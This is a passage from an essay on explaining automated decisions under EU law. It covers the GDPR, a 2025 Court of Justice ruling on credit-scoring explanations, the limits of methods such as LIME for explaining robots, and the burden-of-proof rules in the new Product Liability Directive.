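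Khan and Olds also write that a European "right to explanation" enacted in 2016 requires an immediate explanation. They mean the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important automated decisions about them, but normally allows a month for the reply. LIME could easily meet that deadline, though it may be too slow for someone standing in front of a robot.

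On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could help to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

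A complete account of the network would fail the Court's test if the customer couldn't follow it, and a plausible story would fail if it didn't describe the principles the company really applied. NICO's reasons for its board-game moves, which came from a separate program, would not qualify. When a model has only a few inputs, such as income and age, a company can often find an explanation by changing one and running the model again. This would be harder for a robot guard that turned someone away because it didn't recognise their face, since its input is thousands of pixels and a list of altered pixels would mean nothing to that person.

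Someone injured by a robot may get more help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims normally have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the product's technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, even after the maker has disclosed its evidence, they need only show that the point is likely. The court must then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise, which would be hard for a company that can't explain why its robot ran into someone.
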